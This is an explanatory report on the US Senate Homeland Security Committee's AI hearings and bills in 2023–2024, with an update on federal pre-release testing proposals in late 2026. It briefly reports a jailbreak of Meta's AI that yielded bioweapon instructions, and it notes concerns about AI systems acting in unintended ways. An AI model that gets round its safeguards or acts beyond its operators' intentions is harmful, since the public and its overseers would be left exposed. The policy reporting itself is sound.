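# The Senate Homeland Security Committee's work on AI, 2023–2024: the Emerging Threats subcommittee and the full committee under Gary Peters

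## How the committee and its subcommittee shared the subject of AI

The Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC) is the US Senate committee that oversees the federal government's agencies, civil service, records and spending. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), the full committee, chaired by Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, held five hearings on artificial intelligence, most of them about how federal agencies buy and use it, and approved several bills on the same subject. Its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, chaired by Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, held one hearing on AI and other advanced technologies as dangers to national security.

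All seven members of the subcommittee also sat on the full committee, so they could vote there on whatever it did about AI. *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), the report on its work that the committee must give the Senate after each Congress, lists the members of both. The full committee had fifteen senators at any one time, eight on the majority side and seven Republicans. Rand Paul of Kentucky was the ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority. The subcommittee's members were Hassan, Kyrsten Sinema, Jacky Rosen and Jon Ossoff for the majority, and Mitt Romney of Utah (the ranking member), James Lankford and Rick Scott for the Republicans. The subcommittee dated from 2021, and Paul was its ranking member until he moved up to the same post on the full committee and Romney replaced him.

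The committee's rules for this Congress, reproduced in full in the Congressional Record's *Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Rules of Procedure* (2023), left Hassan a good deal of freedom. The subcommittee set its own meeting dates, and no rule required her to clear the subject of a hearing with Peters. Peters chose the subcommittee's members after consulting Paul and the majority senators, and he and Paul were ex officio members without a vote. Hassan had to notify both men in writing before issuing a subpoena, and notify Peters when the subcommittee had approved a bill.

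### From a hearing to a law

A hearing usually takes place early in a bill's progress, though some hearings are held without a bill. The committee or subcommittee announces the date and subject, normally at least five working days ahead. Witnesses submit written statements and then answer senators' questions. Under the full committee's rules, one senator is enough to take testimony.

To send a bill to the full Senate, a committee first holds a markup, a meeting scheduled by the chair at which members propose amendments and then vote on sending the bill forward. A majority of the committee must be physically present for that vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Standing Committees' Rules on Legislative Activities and Executive Business* (2016) explains that this is one of the Senate-wide rules individual committees have to follow. Absent senators can record their position by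 proxy, but the proxy does not count in the tally. The committee had fifteen members, so at least eight had to be present. The subcommittee's seven senators could not have sent a bill to the Senate on their own even if they had all agreed, so the rules sent any bill they approved through the full committee.

A bill that passes this vote is called a reported bill. It still has to pass the full Senate, pass the House of Representatives in identical form and, ordinarily, get the president's signature. If it hasn't completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

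Most bills lapse, and any AI bill from the committee faced the same odds. The Senate referred 568 bills to HSGAC in the 118th Congress, 450 from senators and 118 from the House. According to the committee's activity report, it reported 169 bills, and 97 of the measures it had received became law. Of those 97 laws, 68 named post offices, leaving 29 others. The report elsewhere gives the number of laws as 96, and its other totals are also slightly inconsistent.

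A hearing by itself lets senators put sworn testimony on the public record, subpoena documents and learn enough to write a bill or decide against one, but they cannot order an agency or a company to do anything. Peters valued the learning for its own sake. Before his second hearing, he told Fox News that he "would be hesitant with regulation until we have a full picture" (*Artificial intelligence changing political landscape after RNC turns to tech*). Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) records that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" insufficient for AI. He set up a separate series of forums for senators and outside experts.

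Hearings do not always come before the bills they are supposed to inform. By his third hearing, in September 2023, Peters had already introduced a bill to put a Chief AI Officer in every agency and another to train federal managers, as the committee noted that day in its press release, *Peters Convenes Hearing to Examine How Federal Government Purchases Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The activity report presents his AI bills as a response to what the committee had learned at its hearings, but the September hearing could only help build support for these two bills or suggest amendments.

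### Who had authority over what

Neither body's written jurisdiction mentions AI. The full committee's jurisdiction comes mainly from Rule XXV of the Senate's standing rules, which lists the subjects on which it receives bills, including the civil service, government information, the organisation of the executive branch, and budget and accounting measures. The list also omits procurement, the process by which agencies choose and pay for goods and services. The committee's authority over procurement seems to come from a broader duty in the same rule, to study "the efficiency, economy, and effectiveness of all agencies and departments of the Government", and from its power under a separate Senate resolution to investigate government contracts.

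All of this concerns the government's own conduct, so a bill telling agencies what to demand of the AI they buy fits the list much better than a bill to license private AI developers. Peters also saw procurement rules as a way to reach the wider market. He argued in Nextgov/FCW's *Improving government capacity is key for AI deployment, experts tell Congress* that how the government procures AI would affect the whole economy, and he called procurement "a very effective way for us to think about AI regulation".

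The committee could investigate more widely than it could legislate. A Senate resolution, S. Res. 59, allowed "the committee, or any duly authorized subcommittee" to extend its inquiries to any person or corporation. This authority allowed Peters's staff to publish a report in June 2024 on hedge funds' use of AI in trading, although the committee would have had trouble claiming jurisdiction over a bill on that subject.

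The subcommittee's jurisdiction covered waste and fraud in federal spending, emerging threats to national and economic security, and the government's readiness for terrorism, disinformation, climate change, "disruptive technologies" and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks. It also covered nuclear export policy, civil rights at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the modernisation of federal information technology. Hassan's AI hearing fell under disruptive technologies, and the possible use of AI to make biological weapons also related to readiness for biological attacks.

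The formal jurisdictions of the committee and subcommittee overlapped heavily. Software that a federal agency buys is federal information technology, and a bad contract for it is wasteful spending, so Hassan could have held hearings on AI procurement within her remit. She had held a hearing on ageing computer systems at DHS four months before her AI hearing. Peters could equally have taken the national security side, because the same Senate resolution directed the committee to examine how well the government's national security methods and staffing were keeping up with new problems. He held a general hearing on threats to the homeland in October 2023, and national security was among the topics at his first AI hearing, where one witness was Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US government. One of the three witnesses at Hassan's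 AI hearing six months later, Jeff Alstott, also came from RAND.

### The hearings

Six hearings in the 118th Congress centred on AI, or on AI along with other technologies. The table lists each hearing's number in Peters's series on AI, as given in the activity report, and whether the report's chapter on AI includes the hearing.

| Date | Body | Title | Number in the series | In the AI chapter? |
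|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Full committee | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | None given | Yes |
| 16 May 2023 | Full committee | Artificial Intelligence in Government | Second | Yes |
| 14 September 2023 | Full committee | Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement | Third | Yes |
| 19 September 2023 | Subcommittee | Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security | None given | No |
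| 8 November 2023 | Full committee | The Philosophy of AI: Learning from History, Shaping our Future | Fourth | No |
| 10 January 2024 | Full committee | Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience | "First" | No |

Only one of the nine events that the subcommittee listed for the whole Congress centred on AI, and it also covered quantum computing, drones and bioengineering. The other eight dealt with the Boston Marathon bombing ten years on, old computer systems at DHS, cyberattacks on schools (a roundtable in New Hampshire), pandemic relief fraud, fentanyl, export control enforcement and, in both years, the annual survey of duplicated federal programmes by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The April 2024 session on export controls came closest to AI, because it dealt with keeping advanced technology with military uses away from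 rival states.

Hassan's subcommittee gave AI a similar share of its hearings to the full committee's, with one out of nine (11 per cent) compared with five out of 37 (about 14 per cent) under Peters. They differed more in what followed the hearings. The activity report has a section on legislation for each of the other two subcommittees but none for Hassan's. Its output consisted of hearings and studies it requested from the GAO, and none of the studies' titles mentions AI.

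### The committee's own account

Peters submitted the activity report to the Senate in March 2025, after Republicans had won the majority and Paul had become chairman. Its chapter on AI opens with the statement that Peters convened three hearings in 2023 on the procurement and use of AI in the federal government, then describes the hearings in March, May and September. The chapter omits the November hearing and Hassan's hearing, although both appear, with their witnesses, in the report's later lists of hearings. It also omits the January 2024 hearing, which was directly about government use of AI.

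Carelessness explains the count of three better than a strict reading of "procurement and use" does. Such a reading might exclude the November hearing, where witnesses spoke about economics, history and ethics, but the March hearing was just as general and is counted. Similar mistakes appear elsewhere. The chapter places the September 2023 hearing after the publication of the hedge-fund report, which came out in June 2024, although the chapter's own footnotes give the correct dates. The hearing list has Peters's series reaching its "fourth part" in November 2023 and then its "first part" in January 2024. In the section on Hassan's subcommittee, the committee announces thirteen GAO reports but lists sixteen.

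Hassan's hearing was probably omitted because the AI chapter is a record of what the chairman did, rather than because of rivalry or error. Peters wrote or introduced every bill in the chapter, and other senators appear as his partners. He did not convene Hassan's hearing, and it led to no bill of his, so it had no natural place there. Hassan's side did little to make up for the omission. The paragraph summing up her subcommittee's two years names six of its subjects, but not AI.

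According to Nextgov/FCW, a federal technology news outlet, Peters said that the committee had held five hearings on AI in 2023, before the one on 10 January 2024. The official list shows four full-committee hearings on AI in 2023. Peters may have counted Hassan's subcommittee hearing as the fifth, which would suggest that he saw it as part of a common effort.

His prepared text suggests otherwise, though it does not settle the matter. Peters (2024), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, wrote, "in just the last year, I've convened five hearings on artificial intelligence". He did not list them or mention the subcommittee. All five full-committee hearings, including the one he was opening, took place within the ten months from March 2023 to January 2024, so they fit "the last year". Hassan had convened the subcommittee's hearing, so "I've convened" would be an odd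 way to refer to it. Most likely, Peters included that day's hearing and the reporter took "the last year" to mean 2023.

### Whether anyone planned the division

Peters worked on the government's own use of AI and Hassan on the catastrophic risks. The limited evidence suggests that these were two separate efforts, though together they look like a sensible division of labour. Neither the senators nor their staff are known to have said publicly that they planned it that way.

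Peters at first included the dangers of AI in his own plans for hearings. He told Fox News that he hoped to hold an AI hearing in every Senate work period, each on a different topic, and that he wanted to hear about the opportunities "as well as some of the threats". He did not mention the subcommittee. Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, called the May hearing "the second in a series that I plan to convene". Hassan's hearing was probably not part of that series, and the best available evidence is the committee's numbering. It called November's hearing the fourth, which would have been the fifth if Hassan's had counted.

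In the committee's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), Hassan said she was holding her hearing because Congress had paid considerable attention to many public safety risks from AI but less to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as terrorists using it to develop unconventional weapons. She thanked Romney and his staff for working with her on the hearing, and Romney's press release, *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, also presented it as their joint work. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Peters or his series, which had reached its third instalment five days earlier. Neither Peters nor Paul attended, though both were entitled to.

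The two offices may still have had an understanding. Under the notice rule, the subcommittee should have announced its hearing by about 12 September, before the procurement hearing, so the staffs very probably knew of each other's dates and may well have discussed who would cover what. Hassan also took part in both efforts. *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), a memo by the law firm Akin Gump, lists her as one of four senators who took part in Peters's hearing of January 2024.

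## The subcommittee's hearing on AI and national security

The hearing of 19 September 2023 lasted just under an hour and a half. Five of the subcommittee's seven senators attended, but only Hassan, Romney and Lankford spoke. All three witnesses had worked in government before moving to research institutes. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had helped write the Defense Department's AI policy. Jeff Alstott, of RAND, had served on the National Security Council. Dewey Murdick ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had been chief analytics officer at DHS.

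Both senior senators came to the hearing worried about AI. According to the committee's transcript, Romney called himself "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, though he expected it to help medicine and make businesses more productive. He had heard four ideas for limiting the danger: an international agreement, a federal agency for AI, expert testing of new models before release, and tracking the powerful chips that AI needs. He did not know whether an international agreement or chip tracking was realistic.

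Allen grouped AI with other technologies that were becoming cheaper and easier to use. He said high costs had long restricted some dangerous capabilities to governments, and that this protection was weakening. In 2016 the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, typically using commercial drones that cost about $650. Many American defences against drones attack the radio link to the pilot, so they would fail against a drone that flies itself.

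He was also concerned about deepfakes, realistic forged media, and suggested requiring software companies to build in signs of forgery that a computer could detect. Romney objected that China, Russia and Iran would ignore such a rule. Allen agreed but thought the rule would still stop amateurs.

### Hassan's idea of safe design

Hassan's proposal went further than anything the witnesses asked for. She was working on a framework to support research into AI that is safe in its basic design, so that criminals could not easily abuse it and it could not easily behave in unexpected and harmful ways. She said Congress should eventually look at restricting all AI hardware to running only such systems.

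She had two dangers in mind. The first was jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. A researcher had told senators the week before that his team needed only $800 and a few hours to get instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI. The second danger was that future systems running critical infrastructure might act in ways nobody intended.

Murdick supported the research, but said of the hardware controls that there was "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented". He thought they might be possible after a good deal of basic research. A chip does the same kinds of arithmetic whichever model it runs, so Hassan's plan would need an agreed test of what counts as safe and a way for the chip to enforce it. Murdick suggested that regulators use a method they already knew and license the users of certain models, as states license drivers, once those users had learned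 when to trust the system.

When asked what research would make AI safer, Alstott singled out mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to learn how it represents concepts and makes decisions. He warned that any safety technique, including this one, would fail in the long run if it lagged behind the models' growing power.

### Alstott's six proposals

Alstott wanted checks on how companies build and release AI, and on the biological materials that someone might misuse with its help. Once a developer publishes a whole model online, he argued, nobody can stop it spreading, so oversight has to begin earlier, with the hardware and the training. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his written testimony, proposed six measures:

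1. Operators of large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government and protect them against cyberattack. They would also have to know who their customers were whenever someone ran a computation big enough to be the training of a powerful model.
2. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, would have to keep them from being stolen or leaked, both during and after training. So would the companies handling the hardware. Alstott suggested applying this to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion), several times more than any model had used by then.
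3. The same developers would undergo an independent assessment of whether the model, or its spread, threatened national security. It would include a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during training and a safety review before release. A model that failed could be held back until the developer had fixed the problem. Alstott compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.
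4. The government would create a "safe harbor" in which companies and public bodies could tell each other about safety and security problems in their AI and work on solutions. The term usually implies some legal protection for those who come forward, but Alstott did not specify any.
5. Companies that make genetic material to order, including laboratories that customers operate remotely, would have to check who their customers were. So would sellers of the machines that make it.
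6. Genetic material above a set length would have to go through screening for its potential to cause disease. The government would support a shared, regularly updated screening system, which Alstott expected to lower the companies' costs.

The first three measures would have regulated private AI companies and their suppliers, while Peters's bills addressed the conduct of federal agencies. Alstott said oversight would help the companies compete by making American products more reliable, but he did not estimate what it would cost them.

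Allen favoured a similar approach. In his written testimony to the committee, he called for licensing the most advanced models and requiring cloud companies to know which customers were using their computers to develop such models.

### How much AI adds to the biological risk

Alstott and Murdick both wanted mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material. They disagreed about whether chatbots had made an attack much easier.

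Alstott wrote in his prepared testimony that existing AI could help people outside government plan and carry out a biological attack. He argued that a lack of information and expertise had been the last barrier to such attacks, because the materials are much easier to obtain than those for a nuclear weapon. When Hassan questioned him, he was more cautious about the current risk. He said that researchers were still working out its size, and that RAND was running an experiment comparing teams with and without AI, but he was confident only that the risk would grow.

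Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, replied that the information barrier was already low. People could find scientific protocols and video tutorials online, and a chatbot was a "convenient tool" for bringing them together. He thought Congress should worry more about physical materials. Companies selling synthetic DNA had no duty to screen their orders, because the 2010 federal guidance was voluntary. Allen said existing controls relied largely on lists of known pathogens, so he wanted research into recognising dangerous ones not on those lists.

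The results of RAND's experiment were closer to Murdick's view. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported RAND's final results in *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, finding that using the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack. The study had only 15 small teams, and Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating it or a similar experiment as conclusive.

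AI's scientific knowledge has improved greatly since the hearing. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was less clear whether this knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory.

A trial in the summer of 2025 tested that directly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes how researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the formal account of the trial, reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of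 the internet-only group.

Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures, though the overall pattern was not statistically significant. AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a February 2026 study, found that novices with AI outperformed experts as well as novices who had only the internet.

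Murdick's assessment fits the best evidence on the chatbots of 2023. Alstott was right that AI would lower the knowledge barrier, but it is still uncertain how much it lowers the barrier of practical skill. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Who should be in charge

After the opening statements, Romney told the witnesses that he had understood about half of their recommendations. He did not think senators could work out the details and draft a bill: "It is just not going to happen." If he were running a company, he said, he would first put one person in charge and have that person hire experts on each threat. He asked whether the job should go to DHS or a new agency, and how much time there was.

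Alstott thought existing agencies could handle most uses of AI. The Department of Transportation could deal with self-driving cars, for instance, and the Department of Health and Human Services with medical AI. But he thought no part of government had clear authority to stop someone from releasing an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. He named four bodies that could hold that authority: an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Commerce (particularly its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls) and the Department of Energy.

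Murdick wanted to start by collecting information. He called for both voluntary and mandatory reporting of harms from AI, more skilled auditors and a catalogue of the powers agencies already had. He thought a new agency might help fill gaps, but he had seen new organisations make mistakes when they received too much money at once, and others languish when their budgets never grew. He proposed releasing funding in stages, as the agency met clear goals. In reply to Romney's question about time, he said reporting of harms should begin immediately, while there was probably longer to prepare for superintelligent systems.

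Allen thought Congress should consider a new agency, or a new organisation inside an existing one, for general-purpose AI systems. He argued that existing regulators are fairly good at dealing with AI that has a specific use, such as recognising military vehicles in satellite images, but that a chatbot fits no single regulator because it can give medical, financial and engineering advice. He also thought the new body should be able to work without international agreement, because China's military had refused every request for talks on military AI risks that the Pentagon made while he worked there.

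He also doubted that the government had people qualified for the job. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he had worked, was allowed 100 staff, but some of the military personnel sent there knew little about AI, and there was no course to train them.

### Data and contracts

Lankford moved the discussion to procurement, the subject of Peters's hearing five days earlier. He said AI companies were asking agencies for government data, and gave the example of scans of vehicles at the border. He asked who would own the scans after an agency gave them to a company to train a system that detects fentanyl. The company might reuse or resell them, he said, or a Chinese firm might buy a stake in the company.

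Murdick had worked with a DHS system whose contract left out government ownership of the data, so the department had to pay every time it extracted any. He suggested placing data in a trust whose managers would have a legal duty to act in the public interest.

Allen didn't think Congress should write one rule for all government data, because some of it should stay secret and some should be free to everyone. He preferred training the officials who write contracts and letting them decide. Lankford replied that the idea of bureaucratic flexibility "makes the hair on the back of my neck stand up". The PREPARED for AI Act, Peters's 2024 bill on how agencies buy and use AI, later dealt with data ownership in contracts.

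### Export controls

Allen devoted much of his written testimony to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In October 2022 the Biden administration had restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but the bureau was short of staff and had poor technology for enforcing the rules. Its databases crashed routinely, and analysts did much of their work with Google searches and Excel. Allen recommended another $44.6 million a year for technology, enforcement staff and secure offices. At the hearing he said that the whole bureau had about 300 people, while a single Chinese chip company had reportedly assigned 800 to replacing American technology.

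On 10 April 2024, Hassan held a separate hearing on enforcement. The witnesses were Eun Young Choi of the Justice Department, Kevin Kurland of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and James Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations, part of DHS. They discussed what powers and money they needed and how to coordinate their work at home and abroad.

The majority staff of the full committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reached a similar view of the bureau in an investigation published in December 2024. According to the committee's activity report, the staff found that Congress had given the bureau too little money to update its "woefully outdated" computer systems or carry out enough checks abroad. They also criticised the bureau for relying too heavily on companies' voluntary compliance.

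### The framework and the bill

Six days after the export-control hearing, Romney and three senators from outside the subcommittee, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a framework for federal oversight of frontier models. Hassan did not co-author it. The four senators sent it to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, according to *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024). The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

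On 19 December 2024 the four senators, now joined by Hassan, introduced a bill based on the framework. Romney helped write it, although he had told the witnesses that this kind of bill would never happen. The table compares the two proposals with the main ideas from the hearing.

| Idea at the hearing | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters | Companies selling or renting computing power would report large purchases or use | Owners of the largest data centres would report their location and ownership |
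| Check customers for computing power | Yes, especially foreign customers | Yes, for foreign customers |
| Protect frontier models from theft | Yes | Yes |
| Independent assessment | Notice before training; evaluation and a licence before release | Developer runs a government-designed test; government may review the results and prohibit release |
| Safe harbour for sharing problems | No | No |
| Gene synthesis checks and screening | No | No |
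| Hardware that runs only safe AI | No | No |

The assessment changed the most. Alstott had wanted independent checks at three stages. The framework kept an evaluation before release, and the licence could restrict a riskier model to approved customers. Under the bill, according to AGORA's copy of the full text, developers would test their own models and send the results to a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office could take up to 90 days for its review and prohibit release if it found that the developer had not adequately addressed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

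*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, called this a "take-home test" with a presumption of approval. But knowingly releasing a prohibited model could bring ten years in prison, and breaking the bill's other rules could cost a company $1 million a day.

The bill also addressed Romney's question about who should be in charge by giving the role to an under secretary of commerce, subject to Senate confirmation. To help with the shortage of expertise Allen had described, the office could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies.

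Both proposals almost entirely left out Hassan's concern about systems acting in unintended ways. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, objected to this omission and warned that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well. The bill required studies of unforeseen risks but barred the new office from making developers test for anything beyond the listed threats.

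The hearing probably influenced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which cites it by name in one of its findings. According to that finding, the subcommittee heard that advanced AI could contribute to extreme security risks and that the government might lack the authority to respond. The second point closely matches Alstott's testimony.

The origin of the individual measures is less certain. Both proposals used Alstott's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the framework cites Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed six weeks after the hearing, as its source. Three of the framework's four options for an oversight body were also on Alstott's list: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. The fourth was an interagency body, where Alstott had listed DHS. These were fairly obvious candidates, so the overlap is only weak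 evidence that the senators took them from him.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, so it never came before HSGAC. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later, as Romney was leaving the Senate.

### Proposals in late 2026

Proposals for the federal government to assess AI models before release have returned to Congress with more support. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A month later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

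By 4 December three further proposals were under discussion: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. Romney's bill had the same basic structure, though the new sponsors may not have worked from it.

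Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the April 2024 framework because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SI Force, a White House body, has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

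## Peters's five hearings on AI and government

Peters opened his series on 8 March 2023 with a general hearing that covered national security as well as the government's own use of AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, gave warnings there that included much of what his colleague Jeff Alstott later told Hassan's subcommittee. Peters then narrowed the series to AI in government.

### March 2023: risks and opportunities

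Matheny said the country was unprepared for the use of AI in new cyber weapons, large disinformation campaigns and the design of biological weapons. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records eight proposals from him, including a regulatory framework for AI and more spending on defence against biological attacks. He also wanted the government to consider tracking where the most powerful computing hardware went and what its owners used it for. Alstott's proposal on reporting large computing clusters was a more detailed version of this idea.

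Hassan asked Matheny about cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. He replied that AI tools for writing software could give many more people the offensive abilities that only governments then had. He said defenders could use the same tools, and he did not know which side would benefit more. He also advised caution about publishing language models openly. Senator Richard Blumenthal answered that open publication would help transparency, and neither man pursued the conflict between caution and transparency.

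The other two witnesses were more concerned about AI that makes bad decisions about people. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, cited an automated system in Peters's home state of Michigan that had wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. Some of those people went bankrupt. She wanted companies to analyse and document their high-risk systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He asked Congress to require testing, clear explanations and human supervision wherever companies or agencies used AI that affected people's rights or access to important services.

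Venkatasubramanian and Givens disagreed most sharply with Matheny when Peters asked about artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-like abilities. Venkatasubramanian said it did not worry him much. He expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms as existing ones, so he thought rules for present problems would adapt to later technology. Givens also wanted to deal with present harms first. Matheny didn't know how soon such AI would arrive, but thought independent testing and control of the hardware supply were worthwhile regardless of the timing.

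Venkatasubramanian's argument applies better to the harms he studied than to the ones Matheny described. His safeguards would catch systems that make mistakes or discriminate, but a model that gives an attacker accurate help with a pathogen is working properly, so it could pass those tests.

No Republican questioned the witnesses. Ron Johnson, standing in for Paul, had asked for the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video. Peters said that witnesses had to appear in person after an interview with staff, and that he had received Peterson's name on a Friday evening, with two working days left before the hearing. Johnson called this a pretext, read out parts of Peterson's testimony on surveillance and deepfakes, and announced a Republican boycott.

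Near the end, Matheny said federal purchasing could change how private companies behave. The government could require the AI it bought to meet standards of safety and reliability, and have independent auditors check that it did. The government would not be the main buyer, he said, but companies would find it sensible to make all their systems meet the same standard. Peters made this idea the subject of his third hearing.

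### May 2023: what agencies knew about their own AI

The second hearing, on 16 May, was about whether agencies had the rules and staff to use AI responsibly. OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Judiciary subcommittee the same day, and Sawlani noted in a summary for a software industry association that the Judiciary hearing drew most of the attention.

Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, gave the most detailed account of harm in *AI in Government* (Eppink, 2023). He represented people with developmental disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In 2012 the state suddenly cut some of their annual care budgets by more than 30 per cent. It refused to explain its method, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered it to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

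More than two thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the agency's own systems. No official could explain the cuts. A federal court ruled the system unconstitutional, but only after the families' lawyers had spent over $40,000 on experts. The case was still going after eleven years. Eppink wanted federal agencies to regulate automated decisions in the programmes they fund, with independent audits and an easy way to get a human review. He also wanted the people affected to help design the systems.

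His case shows the use and the limits of purchasing rules. Idaho wrote the formulas itself, so rules for buying software would not have covered them. But the state bought one of its two assessment questionnaires from a company, which fought to keep the scoring booklet from the families. A later supplier refused to let Idaho use its questionnaire if Medicaid recipients might see the manual, which the supplier sold online for $130. A contract guaranteeing access could have prevented those disputes.

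Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, gave evidence about federal agencies. Ho (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, reported that 88 per cent of agencies had failed to submit required plans identifying their powers to regulate AI, and that agencies had been inconsistent in publishing lists of their AI uses. The 88 per cent figure is therefore evidence that agencies ignored instructions, not that they misused AI.

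Ho thought the main cause was a shortage of skilled people. Less than 2 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government, while 65 per cent went into industry. Pay was only part of the problem. One Stanford doctoral student gave up on government work because an agency had decades-old software and lacked the right computers. As an example of what capable staff could do, Ho cited the Social Security Administration, whose use of AI to group similar disability appeals cut processing time by 12 per cent in a pilot.

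Taka Ariga, the GAO's chief data scientist, described the same shortage. Ariga (2023) reported in *Key Practices to Help Ensure Accountability in Federal Use of AI* that one agency had more than 2,000 vacancies for people with digital skills. He added that agencies often had limited access to important information about AI systems because they had bought the systems commercially.

Agencies were becoming more open about how they used AI. Parker (2023) told the committee that 20 departments and agencies had listed their uses by 10 May. By December, 20 of the 23 agencies covered by GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses.

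Lynne Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, had been the founding director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office. She said the OMB's failure to issue overdue guidance was slowing agencies down. She wanted rules proportionate to risk, because forecasting hurricanes and deciding who gets benefits need different levels of oversight. She also asked for a Chief AI Officer in every agency and a council of these officers.

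Ho also supported the new posts. The hearing may have contributed to Peters's bill to create them, but Ho pointed out that a federal advisory committee had already recommended them.

Hassan asked Parker about the job Parker had left in August 2022, which was still vacant. Parker said the lack of a leader had made it harder to carry out existing policies, according to Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan*. Hassan then asked Ariga about the safety risks of AI. Four months later, Hassan held her own hearing on the subject.

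### September 2023: regulating by buying

Peters thought government purchasing rules could achieve some of the aims of regulation. If companies applied the government's conditions to their sales to other customers, as Matheny expected, the rules would spread without a law covering the private sector. Peters argued at the 14 September hearing that this was a good time to try, because the industry had not yet agreed on how to evaluate AI for risk and trustworthiness.

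He also had a more immediate reason to look at contracts. The committee's transcript, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024), quotes him saying that agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. He gave no source, and a count of tools does not show their cost or importance. But the figure suggests that rules covering only AI that agencies built themselves would miss much of the AI they used.

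The theory depends on how much companies care about federal business. William Roberts, who had run purchasing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the government the largest buyer in the world. That is true of its total spending, but Matheny had conceded that the government would not be the main customer for AI. A company could also put the required safeguards only in the version it sold to agencies. Testing methods and documentation might spread more easily, since a company that has developed them can reuse them cheaply. No witness gave an example of federal purchasing rules changing a private market.

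### What should go into a contract

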